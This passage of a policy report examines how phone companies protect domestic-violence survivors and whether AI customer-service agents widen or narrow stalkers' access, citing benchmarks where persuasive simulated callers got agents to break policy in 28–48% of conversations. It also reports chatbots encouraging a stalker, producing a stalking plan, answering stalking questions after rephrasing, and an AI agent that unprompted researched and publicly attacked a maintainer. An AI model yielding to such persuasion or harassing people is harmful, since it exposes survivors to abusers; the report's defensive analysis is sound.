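The standard defines this violence as violence within a personal relationship, such as between partners, relatives, or a carer and the person they look after. Someone who has suffered sexual violence from a stranger gets most of the same support. But neither definition seems to cover a woman whose stalker is a stranger and has not been sexually violent. The woman in the Glauner case, who had only exchanged a few messages with her stalker online, might not have qualified. A sensible company would treat her as if she did, since a leaked address is just as dangerous to her.

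### Evidence only in narrow cases

A company may not demand proof of abuse unless the law requires it to, or it reasonably needs the proof to protect an affected person. Even then, it must first check what it already has on file and ask for the minimum. If it asked for the proof to protect an affected person, it must destroy the evidence after seeing it. During the consultation, phone companies told ACMA that a complete ban on demanding proof would invite fraud, while most consumer advocates opposed asking for evidence in any circumstances.

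ACMA's guidance shows how a company can check a claim without asking for documents. In its invented example, a customer called Aisha has a large debt and suspects that her former partner took out services in her name. A specialist checks which devices are linked to her account, where they were used and whether the account changes fit her usual behaviour. The records support her claim, so the company pauses debt collection and separates the disputed services. This works well for debt, but it would do little for a survivor whose abuser shares her home and devices, because the records would look normal.

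In another, less reassuring example, a grandmother asks the company to restore the number of her 16-year-old grandson, who has left his abusive mother, the account holder. Staff accept the boy's word and verify him by "verbal affirmation or knowledge-based questions", but his mother presumably knows the answers too.

The ban on demanding evidence matters most when a survivor wants to keep her phone number. Under an Australian industry code, a company can treat domestic violence as a breach of the abuser's contract, end his right to the number and move it to a new account in her name. Line separation in the US achieves much the same but requires a document. The Australian method is easier for a survivor who has told nobody about the abuse, but it also lets a company take a number away from someone on another person's word. If the company has real doubts about who is abusing whom, asking for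 evidence seems a fair use of the exception to the ban.

### What a safety flag does

A safety flag marks a customer's record for stricter handling because of a risk of abuse. It is useful because what a customer tells one employee of a large company often doesn't reach the others. If the woman Glauner stalked told her Verizon store about the harassment, a flag could have alerted the team that received his forged warrant.

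The Australian standard does not require flags. ACMA's guidance allows them and sets some conditions, but leaves companies to decide several things that determine whether a flag protects anyone.

| | ACMA's guidance | What the company has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | Staff, after the customer gives informed consent | Whether an AI agent can set it, or an advocate can request it |
| Who sees it | Authorised staff only, under a neutral label such as "privacy support required" | Which staff need it, and whether an AI agent should see it |
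| What it changes | Nothing fixed, though good practice for a survivor in hiding includes a suppressed address, restricted access to her record and checks before messages go out | Which of these the flag switches on |
| When it lapses | No rule, though the company should log who activated the flag and when | Whether it ever expires, and who can remove it |

The third row matters most. If a flag only displays a label, a hurried employee may still read out the address. A better flag would make the software withhold the address, block changes to the number and require the account PIN. An AI agent would then need to receive only a notice that it can't complete the request, without the reason.

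A flag shouldn't expire automatically, because a survivor could lose her protection without noticing. But an old flag can cause harm if the company keeps sending messages to a friend she no longer trusts. The company could check with her once a year by the agreed method and leave the flag in place if she doesn't answer. Removing a flag should require stronger identification than adding one, since an abuser posing as her would want it removed.

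Staff can also be a risk. ACMA gives the example of an employee who opens a customer's support history without permission, and notes that the customer may worry that her abuser socialises with someone who works there. The company must tell both the customer and ACMA within two days of learning of such a breach, even if it considers the risk low. However, it must wait if the agreed contact method isn't available yet. The consumer group ACCAN had asked for survivors to be told of breaches, which ordinary Australian privacy law requires only when serious harm is likely.

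### When the abuser shares the account

On a shared account, a flag meant to protect a customer who has disclosed abuse can reveal the disclosure to the abuser. Suppose a wife asks for a flag on an account she holds jointly with her husband. When he next calls, an employee tells him that the account has "privacy support" and asks for a PIN he has never heard of. The label doesn't mention abuse, but he will probably work out who asked for it.

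The standard requires companies to keep the perpetrator from learning that someone has identified as a survivor. To comply, a company would do better to attach the flag to the person rather than the account. The husband could then call about his own line as usual without getting access to her new address, contact method or notes. The company would also have to keep the flag out of the app, the chat transcripts and any copy of the account's data that he requested.

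This can't hide every change. An abusive partner who could see her call records will notice when he no longer can. If the flag will change something he can see, staff should tell her before they switch it on and let her choose the date. A company could also ask every joint account holder for a separate PIN, so that the request wouldn't reveal the flag.

### When the abuser asks for the flag

ACMA tells companies to start by trusting the caller, but warns that the person asking for protection may not be the survivor. If staff have reasonable concerns about this, they can ask for evidence.

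An abuser could want a flag for several reasons. If a flag lets one joint account holder lock the other out, he can use it to cut off his partner's access. If it marks him as the victim, staff may be wary of her when she calls, and he may be able to show the record to a family court. A flag might also pause the collection of his debts, though that is a minor harm by comparison.

Limiting what a flag can do removes most of these incentives. A flag could hide the requester's address and contact details and protect the requester's phone line, but never reduce the other person's access to theirs. Staff could then give flags to both people on an account, as with requests to hide a shared car's location. The record should state only that the customer asked for extra privacy, because that proves nothing in court.

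The danger is greater if an abuser poses as the victim, because he could name his own phone as the safe contact, as he could for security notices. With the flag set, everything would then go to him, which would help keep her out. A basic identity check therefore shouldn't be enough to set a safe contact.

### When the survivor never discloses

Many survivors never tell a phone company about the abuse. Some are afraid, some don't think of it as abuse, and some have the abuser listening. ACMA's guidance gives the example of a migrant woman with a speech impediment whose abuser is also her carer and manages her account. Without an interpreter or information in her language, she may not even be able to ask the company to remove him as her representative.

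The standard requires training on how to identify affected people, but most of the duties start only when the customer identifies herself as affected. An employee who suspects abuse can't reasonably say so, particularly if the abuser may be on the line. Staff could instead offer everyone the same privacy options, in the same words, whenever they update an address or add a representative. A survivor could accept without explaining herself, and an abuser wouldn't learn from the offer that anyone suspected him.

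### What staff tell the abuser

An abuser who loses a number or finds an account closed will often ring to ask why. Under ACMA's guidance, staff must not tell him that domestic violence was involved. They can say that the service "has been closed in line with our account management processes" and offer to set up a new one. They also note on his account that his right to the number has ended, and the company waives any later charges for the number so no bill reaches the survivor.

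These replies are true and give him nothing to argue with. Offering a new service also moves the call on to something staff can do for him. But if staff gave this answer only in abuse cases, callers would soon learn what it meant, so it protects survivors only if staff give it after all sorts of closures.

The company can't hide that the number still works, because the abuser can ring it. He may well guess what happened, so staff should warn the survivor before the change takes effect. Some abusers will be aggressive when they don't get an explanation, and ACMA expects companies to support the employees who take those calls. If an AI agent takes the call, its tools should show it only that the account is closed.

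### Compliance in the first year

The evidence so far is mostly about websites. ACMA checked whether 50 phone companies' websites published information on help for survivors, and found concerns at 17 (*Action on telco consumer protections*, 2026). ACMA's *Summary of outcomes* reports that the companies have since addressed all of these concerns. Still, finding concerns at about a third of the companies was a poor start, because publishing a web page is one of the easiest duties in the standard.

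In the year to June 2026, ACMA completed 53 assessments of compliance with the standard and opened three investigations. At least one investigation concerned a company's duties after a survivor's personal information had leaked. ACMA's summary names no company and lists no fine under the standard. Its work on mobile number fraud in the same year led to just under $4.6 million in penalties. The fraud rules are several years older, so the abuse cases may just need more time. Based on the 2025 figures, a court can order a company to pay up to $250,000 per breach.

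In July 2026, consumer representatives told the regulator that some companies were still inflexible about identity checks or evidence when people experiencing family violence asked for help (ACMA, *Consumer Consultative Forum*, 2026). The minutes include no numbers, but the ban on demanding evidence already applied to every company, so some staff either didn't know the rule or were ignoring it. ACMA (2026) has again made enforcing these protections a priority for 2026–27.

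The published findings don't cover warm transfers, safety flags or contact methods. The regulator could test all three by having trained callers pose as survivors, which would reveal far more than reviewing websites.

### The British approach

Britain regulates this more loosely. Ofcom, the communications regulator, requires phone and broadband companies to have policies for treating vulnerable customers fairly. Its guide *Treating Vulnerable Customers Fairly*, first published in 2020, suggests ways to do this, such as training staff and recording what customers need so they don't have to repeat it, but companies don't have to follow these suggestions. A British company therefore has much more freedom than an Australian one to decide whether to offer an unlinked account or a warm transfer.

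The British rule is better in one respect, because it covers customers whom the company "should otherwise reasonably be aware" may be vulnerable, as well as those who say they are. A British company therefore can't ignore obvious signs of abuse just because the survivor never used the word. The Australian rules are much clearer about what to do after a disclosure. Survivors would be best served by rules that combine the British test for when a company has to act with the Australian list of what it has to do.

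### What support workers can recognise

Staff find it hard to recognise survivors. Yixin Zou and colleagues held five focus groups for *The Role of Computer Security Customer Support in Helping Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* (2021), asking 17 professionals who work with survivors how support staff at computer security companies should handle survivors' cases. The professionals wanted staff to use language that takes account of trauma, refer survivors to support organisations and avoid promising to solve the problem. Such a promise can be dangerous because a survivor who believes her phone is now safe may use it to plan her escape.

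The researchers then discussed these suggestions with 11 customer support practitioners in four more focus groups. The practitioners were interested in training, but they found it hard to tell which customers might be survivors, and frontline staff had limited capacity to help. Zou and colleagues recommended training, partnerships with survivor organisations and counting how often such cases come up.

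The study collected opinions and did not test whether any of this made survivors safer. Its participants also worked with security software, not phone contracts. Still, the two groups' views fit together well and support a modest role for frontline staff, who would notice a possible problem, avoid making it worse and pass the customer to someone with training. An AI agent could play the same role.

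### How well language models answer survivors

Two studies published in 2026 tested how well language models advise survivors about technology. In both, the models did badly on safety.

*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori et al., 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots built for survivors, Ruth and Aimee, on questions collected from research papers, Reddit and Quora. Two researchers compared 268 answers with advice from survivor organisations and other authoritative sources, and rated them for accuracy, completeness and safety. They found fault with 86% of the answers. The share they rated unsafe ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee.

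That test is demanding, because an answer could fail for leaving out one important warning. The most common safety problems were omissions. Answers often lacked a warning that an abuser may become more dangerous when he loses access, or that a survivor should avoid alerting him while she collects evidence. Some advice was also useless in context, such as telling a survivor to secure the home wifi when her abuser lives with her.

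The team also asked 114 survivors to rate answers. Most felt at least somewhat confident about following the advice, and their ratings did not differ significantly between answers the experts considered perfect and the rest. The experts considered only 22 answers perfect, so a real difference could have gone undetected. Even so, relying on survivors to spot a bad answer would be unwise.

When a model suggested that a survivor get her own phone plan, the participant replied that her spouse paid the bills and that it "could lead to an argument as to WHY I want to do it". Her concern bears directly on the unlinked account that Australian companies must offer. Fear of escalation came up 72 times in the survivors' comments. Many also found the answers too long. One answer from Ruth ran to 692 words, which is a lot to read when someone may be watching.

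In *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026), Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues tested newer models on 50 questions from posts on a Reddit forum about stalking. In September 2025 they collected 250 answers from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Ruth and another survivor chatbot, HopeChat. The researchers' reference answers fully supported 16.8% of these, while 19.6% contained damaging guidance, meaning advice that could increase the danger, alert the abuser or destroy evidence. For instance, three of the chatbots (Claude, GPT and Ruth) told a survivor to get old Facebook messages back by unblocking the abuser, but ignored the risk that he would start contacting her again.

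The two studies' figures for unsafe answers seem to differ mainly because the studies counted different things. Prakash and colleagues marked an answer unsafe if it lacked a needed warning, while Tabassum and colleagues looked for harmful recommendations. Neither study compared the models with trained support workers, but Tabassum and colleagues did check other places where survivors look for help. They found damaging guidance in 17.3% of relevant web pages and 13.3% of relevant Reddit threads. The chatbots were not obviously worse than these sources, though the samples aren't directly comparable.

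All these models are now out of date, and the best models of late 2026 may well give better advice. But specialist branding doesn't guarantee good advice. In the second study, 44% of Ruth's answers took too little account of risk, and HopeChat gave no substantive technical guidance more than half the time.

The models could also help abusers. Prakash and colleagues included questions that seemed to come from people who wanted to spy on a partner, and all four models answered some of them. Ruth and Aimee answered two-thirds, though they apparently received only six each.

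### Recognising a disclosure

Neither study tested whether a model can recognise a survivor who hasn't said she is one. Prakash and colleagues' prompt for the general models introduced the user as "an intimate partner abuse victim". A phone company's AI agent gets no such introduction. A survivor may ask why someone else can see her calls in the middle of a conversation about a bill.

The closest evidence is Tabassum and colleagues' finding that HopeChat turned away questions about stalking and harassment that didn't explicitly mention domestic violence. A phone company's agent that screened only for those words would miss many survivors, as would a bank that relied on customers to mention "financial abuse".

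In the first study, the models often left out warnings about escalation even when the prompt stated that the user was a victim and that safety came first. An agent that receives only an ordinary request to remove a user or change a number, without those instructions, will probably leave them out more often.

Companies can reduce this risk by having the agent look for signs of possible danger, such as a customer asking who else can see her account, and offer a private conversation with a trained person. This is simpler than deciding whether a customer is a survivor or advising her on safety, which the agent doesn't need to do. The agent should make the offer readily, because an unnecessary offer takes only a few minutes of staff time, while failing to make a needed one could leave a customer in danger. It should use neutral wording, because the abuser might be reading the chat or typing in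 it.

A company could test this before launch with transcripts in which survivors describe their situation in their own words without mentioning abuse. It would also need conversations with ordinary customers, to see how often the agent makes the offer without cause.

### Handing over to a person

In a warm transfer, whoever first deals with the survivor explains her situation to the next person so that she doesn't have to repeat it. On the phone, this is a spoken briefing before the call goes through, and in a web chat, the written details are made available to the person taking over. Under the ACMA standard, whoever transfers her "may be an individual or an automated computer system", but whoever receives her "must be an individual". An AI agent can therefore start a warm transfer, but a company can't satisfy the rule by passing her to a second AI agent.

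The company must offer a survivor a warm transfer when she is talking to its "personnel", which the standard defines as staff, contractors or agents. It is unclear whether that includes software. If it doesn't, a survivor talking to an AI agent has no clear right to the offer during the chat. The company must still tell her that she can ask for a transfer to its specialist team, if it has one. ACMA could settle the question with one sentence in its guidance.

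A poor handover can also do harm. If the agent's summary leaves out that the abuser reads the customer's email, the specialist may write to her there. The abuser can also read the summary later if it appears in the chat window. The standard requires the company to make the written details of a chat available, but doesn't explicitly require the specialist to read them before replying.

A safer handover might start with the agent asking whether the customer can talk safely and offering the transfer without asking for details. The agent would then pass on what she has already written in a note that the account's other users can't see, with any safe contact method at the top. It would make no changes to the account while she waits. The specialist would read the note and then check the essentials with her, since the agent may have misunderstood.

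The handover also depends on someone being available, and Australian companies only have to provide staff to help survivors during business hours, from nine to five. Outside those hours, an agent can only ask a survivor when and how someone can safely call her back, which isn't enough if her phone stops working at ten at night. The company must then follow her answer.

### A right to reach a human

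Some customers can't reach a person at all. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2023 report *Chatbots in Consumer Finance* described bank customers stuck in "doom loops", in which a chatbot kept giving the same unhelpful answers and offered no way to reach an employee. Instagram users who lost their accounts in 2026 described similar problems to reporters. This evidence comes from complaints, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. A survivor is probably more likely than most customers to get stuck, because her problem rarely matches a menu option.

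The Australian standard gives survivors a limited right to deal with a person. A company must offer at least two ways to reach its support for survivors, such as a phone line, web form, chat or shop, and at least one must connect them to a person. Survivors can't use this right unless they know the service exists, so the standard requires a clear notice on the company's home page and in its app.

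Other laws give the right to customers in general, so nobody has to disclose abuse to use it:

- In the European Union, a directive on financial services sold at a distance, which applies from June 2026, lets customers ask for a human when a company uses online tools such as chatbots. The right covers the period before the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards.
- The GDPR lets people ask for human intervention when a company makes a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. This might cover a refusal to restore an account, but it doesn't cover an ordinary enquiry.
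- Spain passed a broader customer service law in December 2025. It requires large companies and suppliers of basic services to let customers speak to a person, and gives them a year to adapt.
- In the United States, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would make companies disclose when a customer is dealing with AI and transfer her to a human in the country if she asks.

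A general right to reach a person suits survivors who never disclose the abuse, but that person may have no training and no power to help. The practitioners in Zou and colleagues' study already worried about how little frontline staff could do. If the person who answers can't restore a number or hide an address, the survivor waits longer and gets the same answer.

Abusers would have the same right. A man whom the software has refused can ask for an employee and try to persuade them instead. The employee therefore needs to see that the software refused him, and the software should hold staff to the same limits. Only specialists should be able to make exceptions, and they should record why.

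## Whether automated agents widen or narrow the threat

An imperfect AI service agent can still make survivors safer if it does better than the staff who would otherwise take the call, and those staff have set a low standard. In a study by Lee and colleagues, staff at five US carriers moved 39 of the 50 phone numbers that callers asked them to move. Nobody seems to have tested staff and software on the same calls, so the evidence on both sides is indirect.

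### The case for narrowing

The argument that AI agents narrow the threat has five premises: an agent applies the same rule every time, pity and fatigue don't affect it, a company can withhold data the agent doesn't need, the agent logs every request, and nobody can bribe or befriend it.

PolyAI, which sells AI voice agents to call centres, makes most of these points in its marketing. It claims that these agents, unlike people, "can't be tricked by fear or sympathy", and that automated identity checks are consistent and harder to fool.

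The best evidence on the first two premises goes against the vendor. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models a written policy and 33 tools for running an invented shop. Another model played a caller who wanted something the policy explicitly banned, such as a password reset link sent to an unverified address, and who kept trying after a refusal. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, failed in 28% of conversations, and the worst, Mistral Large 3, failed in 48%.

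The researchers also ran the test with a caller who had the same goal and facts but no prepared story or plan of persuasion. The average failure rate was about 20%, compared with 39% for the persuasive caller. Not all of the persuasion was emotional, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of sympathy. But an agent that only applied rules should have done about equally well against both callers.

Software doesn't get tired, but earlier parts of a conversation can still affect it. When the caller first made an unrelated, legitimate request, the average failure rate rose to 56%. Length alone doesn't seem to explain this, because two of the models failed less often in conversations of similar length without that request. Repeating the whole policy just before the attack made almost no difference.

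A failure in this test could mean that the agent did something forbidden, or that it refused correctly but then didn't complete the permitted alternative. The second kind of failure gives an abuser nothing, but it could leave a survivor without help.

A rule in a tool's code applies every time, so the first premise is much stronger for enforced rules than for instructions. But when Hashemi Rad and colleagues added fixed checks on account changes, the average failure rate fell by only about eight percentage points, to 31%. This was partly because the checks could miss violations that were evident only from the conversation, and partly because blocking a forbidden action doesn't make the agent complete the permitted one. Enforced rules are still worth having, but adding a few to a persuadable agent doesn't solve the problem.

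The premise about data is the strongest of the five. PolyAI points out that a company can deny the model direct access to its databases, and a model that never receives an address can't reveal it. But a company could also hide addresses from its human staff, so this is an argument for withholding data from any agent, human or automated.

PolyAI then undermines its own case by recommending knowledge-based verification, which it considers secure because two customers are unlikely to share the same combination of personal details. The combination may be unique, but it only shows which account the caller is asking about, not whether the caller is the customer. An ex-husband who gives his former wife's name and date of birth will be matched to her account.

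Logs can protect people when an abuser describes a plan to a chatbot. In a recent Florida case, OpenAI reported a man to the FBI after he used ChatGPT to plan the murder of his ex-girlfriend, and a court convicted him, according to CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* (2026). But when an abuser successfully poses as a survivor, the log records the request as hers. Logs are more useful for detecting repeated attempts to get into the same account, such as nine in a week, provided the company checks for them.

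The last premise is true within limits. PolyAI gives the example of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, where criminals bribed overseas customer service staff to get customers' personal data. An agent can't take a bribe or be friends with a survivor's ex-husband. Some employees will still be able to read the agent's logs or override its decisions, but if there are fewer of them, an abuser is less likely to know one.

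### The case for widening

The argument that automated agents widen the threat has four premises. A flaw in an agent can be exploited on every account it serves at once. The agent may miss signs that someone is coercing the customer. A survivor may be unable to reach a human who can undo the damage. Abusers can also make repeated attempts at any hour with little effort.

The Instagram takeovers, which affected up to 20,225 people, support the first premise. However, human staff can repeat a flaw just as reliably if their procedures contain it. In tests by Lee and colleagues, AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon moved all 30 numbers because their rules accepted weak proof. Software also lets a company stop a bad practice faster. Meta switched off its recovery tool the day it discovered the problem, while retraining thousands of employees takes much longer.

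An abuser usually wants access to only one woman's account, but a flaw that affects every account still helps him because he doesn't have to find it himself. Once somebody has published a method for exploiting it, he can use it on her account even if he has no technical skill.

There is little direct evidence on how agents handle coercion. In the closest test, by Pai and Xian, agents failed more often than not when a fraudster had manipulated a genuine bank customer. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a British report on chatbots and violence against women, points out that filters that assess one message at a time can't detect harm that builds up over a conversation. The report is about people who ask chatbots for help with abuse, but the same problem may arise with coerced customers, whose messages would also look normal one by one.

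Whether an employee would do better than an AI agent depends on how the survivor makes contact. On the phone, an employee might hear a man in the background telling her what to say. In a web chat, the employee sees the same text as the AI agent, so there is much less reason to expect the employee to do better.

The premise about human help rests mostly on complaints, such as those from locked-out Instagram users. Stricter security could make the problem worse. Hashemi Rad and colleagues therefore used a combined score that gave an agent credit for refusing an attacker only to the extent that it also served honest customers with similar requests. Fixed checks raised this score for all six models. A second language model reviewing each account change stopped slightly more attacks, but the combined score rose much less on average and fell slightly for two models, including Claude Opus 4.8. Companies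 can therefore tighten security without turning away honest customers, but they have to measure both how well their agents stop attackers and how well they serve honest customers.

### An invented example of repeated attempts

The last premise, that attempts are easy to repeat, is easiest to judge with some arithmetic, using invented numbers. Suppose a human clerk wrongly lets an abuser in on 5% of attempts, and an automated agent on only 0.5%. The abuser phones the clerks three times and then gives up, perhaps because he fears someone will recognise his voice. He has no such worry with the automated agent and tries 100 times.

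If *p* is the chance of an error on one attempt and *n* is the number of attempts, the chance that he succeeds at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| | Error rate per attempt | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human clerk | 5% | 3 | about 14% |
| Machine, no limit | 0.5% | 100 | about 39% |
| Machine, limited to three attempts | 0.5% | 3 | about 1.5% |

The AI agent is ten times as accurate as the human clerk, but it protects the survivor less if the number of attempts is unlimited. It is safer than the clerk for up to 30 attempts, but a stalker could plausibly make a hundred. Prosecutors said one man phoned his victim about 600 times in a week, according to KIRO 7's *Man sentenced to 80 months in cyberstalking case made 600 harassing calls* (2026).

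A limit of three attempts makes an automated agent about ten times as safe as a human clerk. The limit only works if it applies to the survivor's account across chat, phone and shops. If it applies only to a single conversation, the abuser can get more attempts by starting another.

If a company limits the number of attempts on an account, an abuser could use them up on purpose to lock the survivor out. When an account reaches the limit, the company should therefore send further requests to a trained person and leave the existing service running.

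Limiting the number of attempts does little to protect a weak agent. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), a study of attempts to get harmful text out of language models, found that such limits helped stronger models considerably and weaker ones very little. Limiting attempts on a customer account would have a similar weakness. At the 28% failure rate of the best agent in the shop test, three attempts would produce at least one failure about 63% of the time, though not every failure in that test gave the caller what he wanted.

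### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so each one has the same chance of success whatever happened before. This is partly realistic because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run, partly at random. *DUMA-Bench* (2026), another test of agents' security, runs each task several times for this reason. But an abuser learns from each refusal, which raises his chances, and a company that connects his attempts can lower them.

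The assumption fails completely if a flaw is repeatable. Suppose the 0.5% is instead the chance that the agent has a flaw that always lets a certain request through. An abuser who makes that request 100 times still has only a 0.5% chance of success, because it works either the first time or never. But if the flaw exists, limiting him to three attempts won't stop him, because he needs only one.

Suppose 10,000 survivors each have an abuser who makes one attempt, with a 0.5% chance of success. If the agent's errors are independent, about 50 abusers get in. If the errors come from a shared flaw, there is a 99.5% chance that none get in and a 0.5% chance that all 10,000 do. The average is 50 either way, but a company whose agent has the shared flaw could go for years without an incident and conclude that the agent was safe.

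Real agents probably make both random errors and errors that come from shared flaws. Limits on attempts deal with the random errors. For shared flaws, a company needs tests before launch, an alarm for unusual patterns across accounts and a way to switch the agent off quickly.

### What stalkers are known to do with AI

Stalkers already use AI, mostly to humiliate and impersonate their victims. The case closest to customer service involves a Massachusetts man who stalked more than a dozen women he knew. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he programmed at least three chatbots with one victim's name, image and personal details. The chatbots held sexual conversations with strangers and told them how to contact or find her. When a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison, the department reported that he had also broken into victims' accounts, but nothing links the chatbots to the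 break-ins.

Several other cases involve AI-generated sexual images. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, an Ohio man sent real and fake nude images to at least six women between December 2024 and June 2025, and sent fake videos of one of them to her co-workers. He received 15 years in prison (Cole, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, 2026). The department also reports that a Michigan man has pleaded guilty to cyberstalking with AI-generated pornography. In June, prosecutors charged a New York man who allegedly posted such images through accounts that appeared to belong to his victim (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026).

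Chatbots have also encouraged stalkers. A Pittsburgh man who harassed 11 women treated ChatGPT as his "therapist" and "best friend", and it urged him to keep going despite the "haters", according to the indictment described in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the 'Haters,' Indictment Says*. He pleaded guilty in March 2026 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking*, 2026) and went to prison that October (WPXI, *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online*, 2026). McGlynn and colleagues cite reporting by the news site Futurism on at least ten cases in which chatbots reinforced a user's fixation on another person. Some of those users later stalked or abused someone.

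Chatbots have also given practical help with stalking in tests. McGlynn and colleagues describe one test in which Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced a detailed plan for stalking an ex-partner. Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, told them that chatbots had answered its questions about how to stalk or harass someone without getting caught. Some refused a direct request but gave much the same information when the testers rephrased it. These tests don't measure how many abusers have tried to get such help.

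There is little research on chatbots and violence against women. McGlynn and colleagues found 2,345 studies that might have been relevant, but only 12 academic studies and four policy reports were. Six of the academic studies were about one companion app, Replika, and nine of the 12 used data from 2023 or earlier. The stalking cases in their report involve general chatbots and companion apps, not companies' customer service agents.

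### What stalkers might do next

None of these cases is known to involve a stalker who used AI to get past customer service, though such calls would be hard to discover. AI that phones a company for an abuser, with or without a cloned voice, is still speculation.

It is at least technically plausible that a stalker or abusive partner could use an AI agent to pressure customer service staff. In both the shop test and Pai and Xian's bank test, a language model played the dishonest caller and kept up the pressure over a long conversation. Some models are unreliable in this role, however, and Hashemi Rad and colleagues had to discard some runs because the model refused to play its part.

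AI could also collect facts about a victim from public sources. This could help someone like Robert Glauner, who knew his victim only by an alias, much more than an ex-husband, who already knows most of those facts. McGlynn and colleagues treat software that acts by itself as an emerging risk and mention an AI agent that did this kind of research unprompted. After a volunteer software maintainer rejected its code, the agent searched the web for personal information about him and published a post attacking him. A stalker would need an agent with much the same abilities, though this one wasn't stalking anyone for a user.

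### The balance for each position

Automation changes little when the abuser holds the account, because the company's rules entitle him to what he asks for. A human employee might notice that something is wrong but often can't act on it, like the bank teller who believed a customer but would have lost her job for helping. Automation could narrow this threat if a company first changed its rules, for example to stop showing one adult's location to another, because the software would apply the new rule to every account on the same day. If the company keeps its old rules, automation only removes the survivor's small chance of reaching an employee willing to bend them.

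When an abuser poses as the survivor, whether an agent widens or narrows the threat depends on how the company has built it. An agent would probably be safer than the staff Lee and colleagues tested if it can't see addresses, can't change contact details without a strong check and allows few attempts per account. It would probably be worse than those staff if it has broad access to records, relies only on written instructions to protect them and sets no limit on attempts. The shop and bank tests suggest that current models are too easily persuaded to be trusted with that much access. If the abuser forces the survivor to make the request herself, automation probably widens the threat on the phone and makes less difference in a chat.

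An abuser who poses as a police officer may not deal with an AI agent. T-Mobile has described a legal team that handles emergency requests, and it is unclear whether any carrier has passed this work to software. In Pai and Xian's test, agents did better against false authority, urgency and sympathy than against most attacks, but the callers were trying to fool a bank rather than the team that handles police requests at a carrier. Software could narrow this threat by blocking any release of data until staff have called the agency back. Letting a model judge whether an emergency sounds genuine would be a serious mistake, because an impostor controls everything the model reads.

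### Measurements that are missing

The most useful missing evidence is a direct comparison of human staff and AI agents. Researchers could give callers everything a former spouse would know, have the same callers contact both a company's staff and its AI agent, and count how many succeed with each. Without a human error rate, nobody can tell whether an agent that fails 28% of the time is an improvement.

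Each caller should also try each task repeatedly, because a single attempt doesn't show whether an error is random or comes from a flaw that works every time. Pai and Xian plan four attempts per task in their full study, which would help, but a determined stalker might make far more. Companies already have better data, and could report how many failed attempts a typical account receives and how often a success follows a long run of failures.

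The test callers should also include genuine survivors, some without their phone or papers. Pai and Xian plan to add honest customers, but not survivors specifically. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* mentions newer simulated customers that can be malicious, manipulative or insistent. None of the tests described here simulates an honest customer whose abuser is beside her, telling her what to type.

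Companies would have to supply two other figures. The first is how long it takes a survivor to reach a person who can reverse an account takeover, since an abuser can do a lot of harm in a weekend. The second is how many takeovers customers blame on someone they know, which companies could find out by adding one question to the complaint form.
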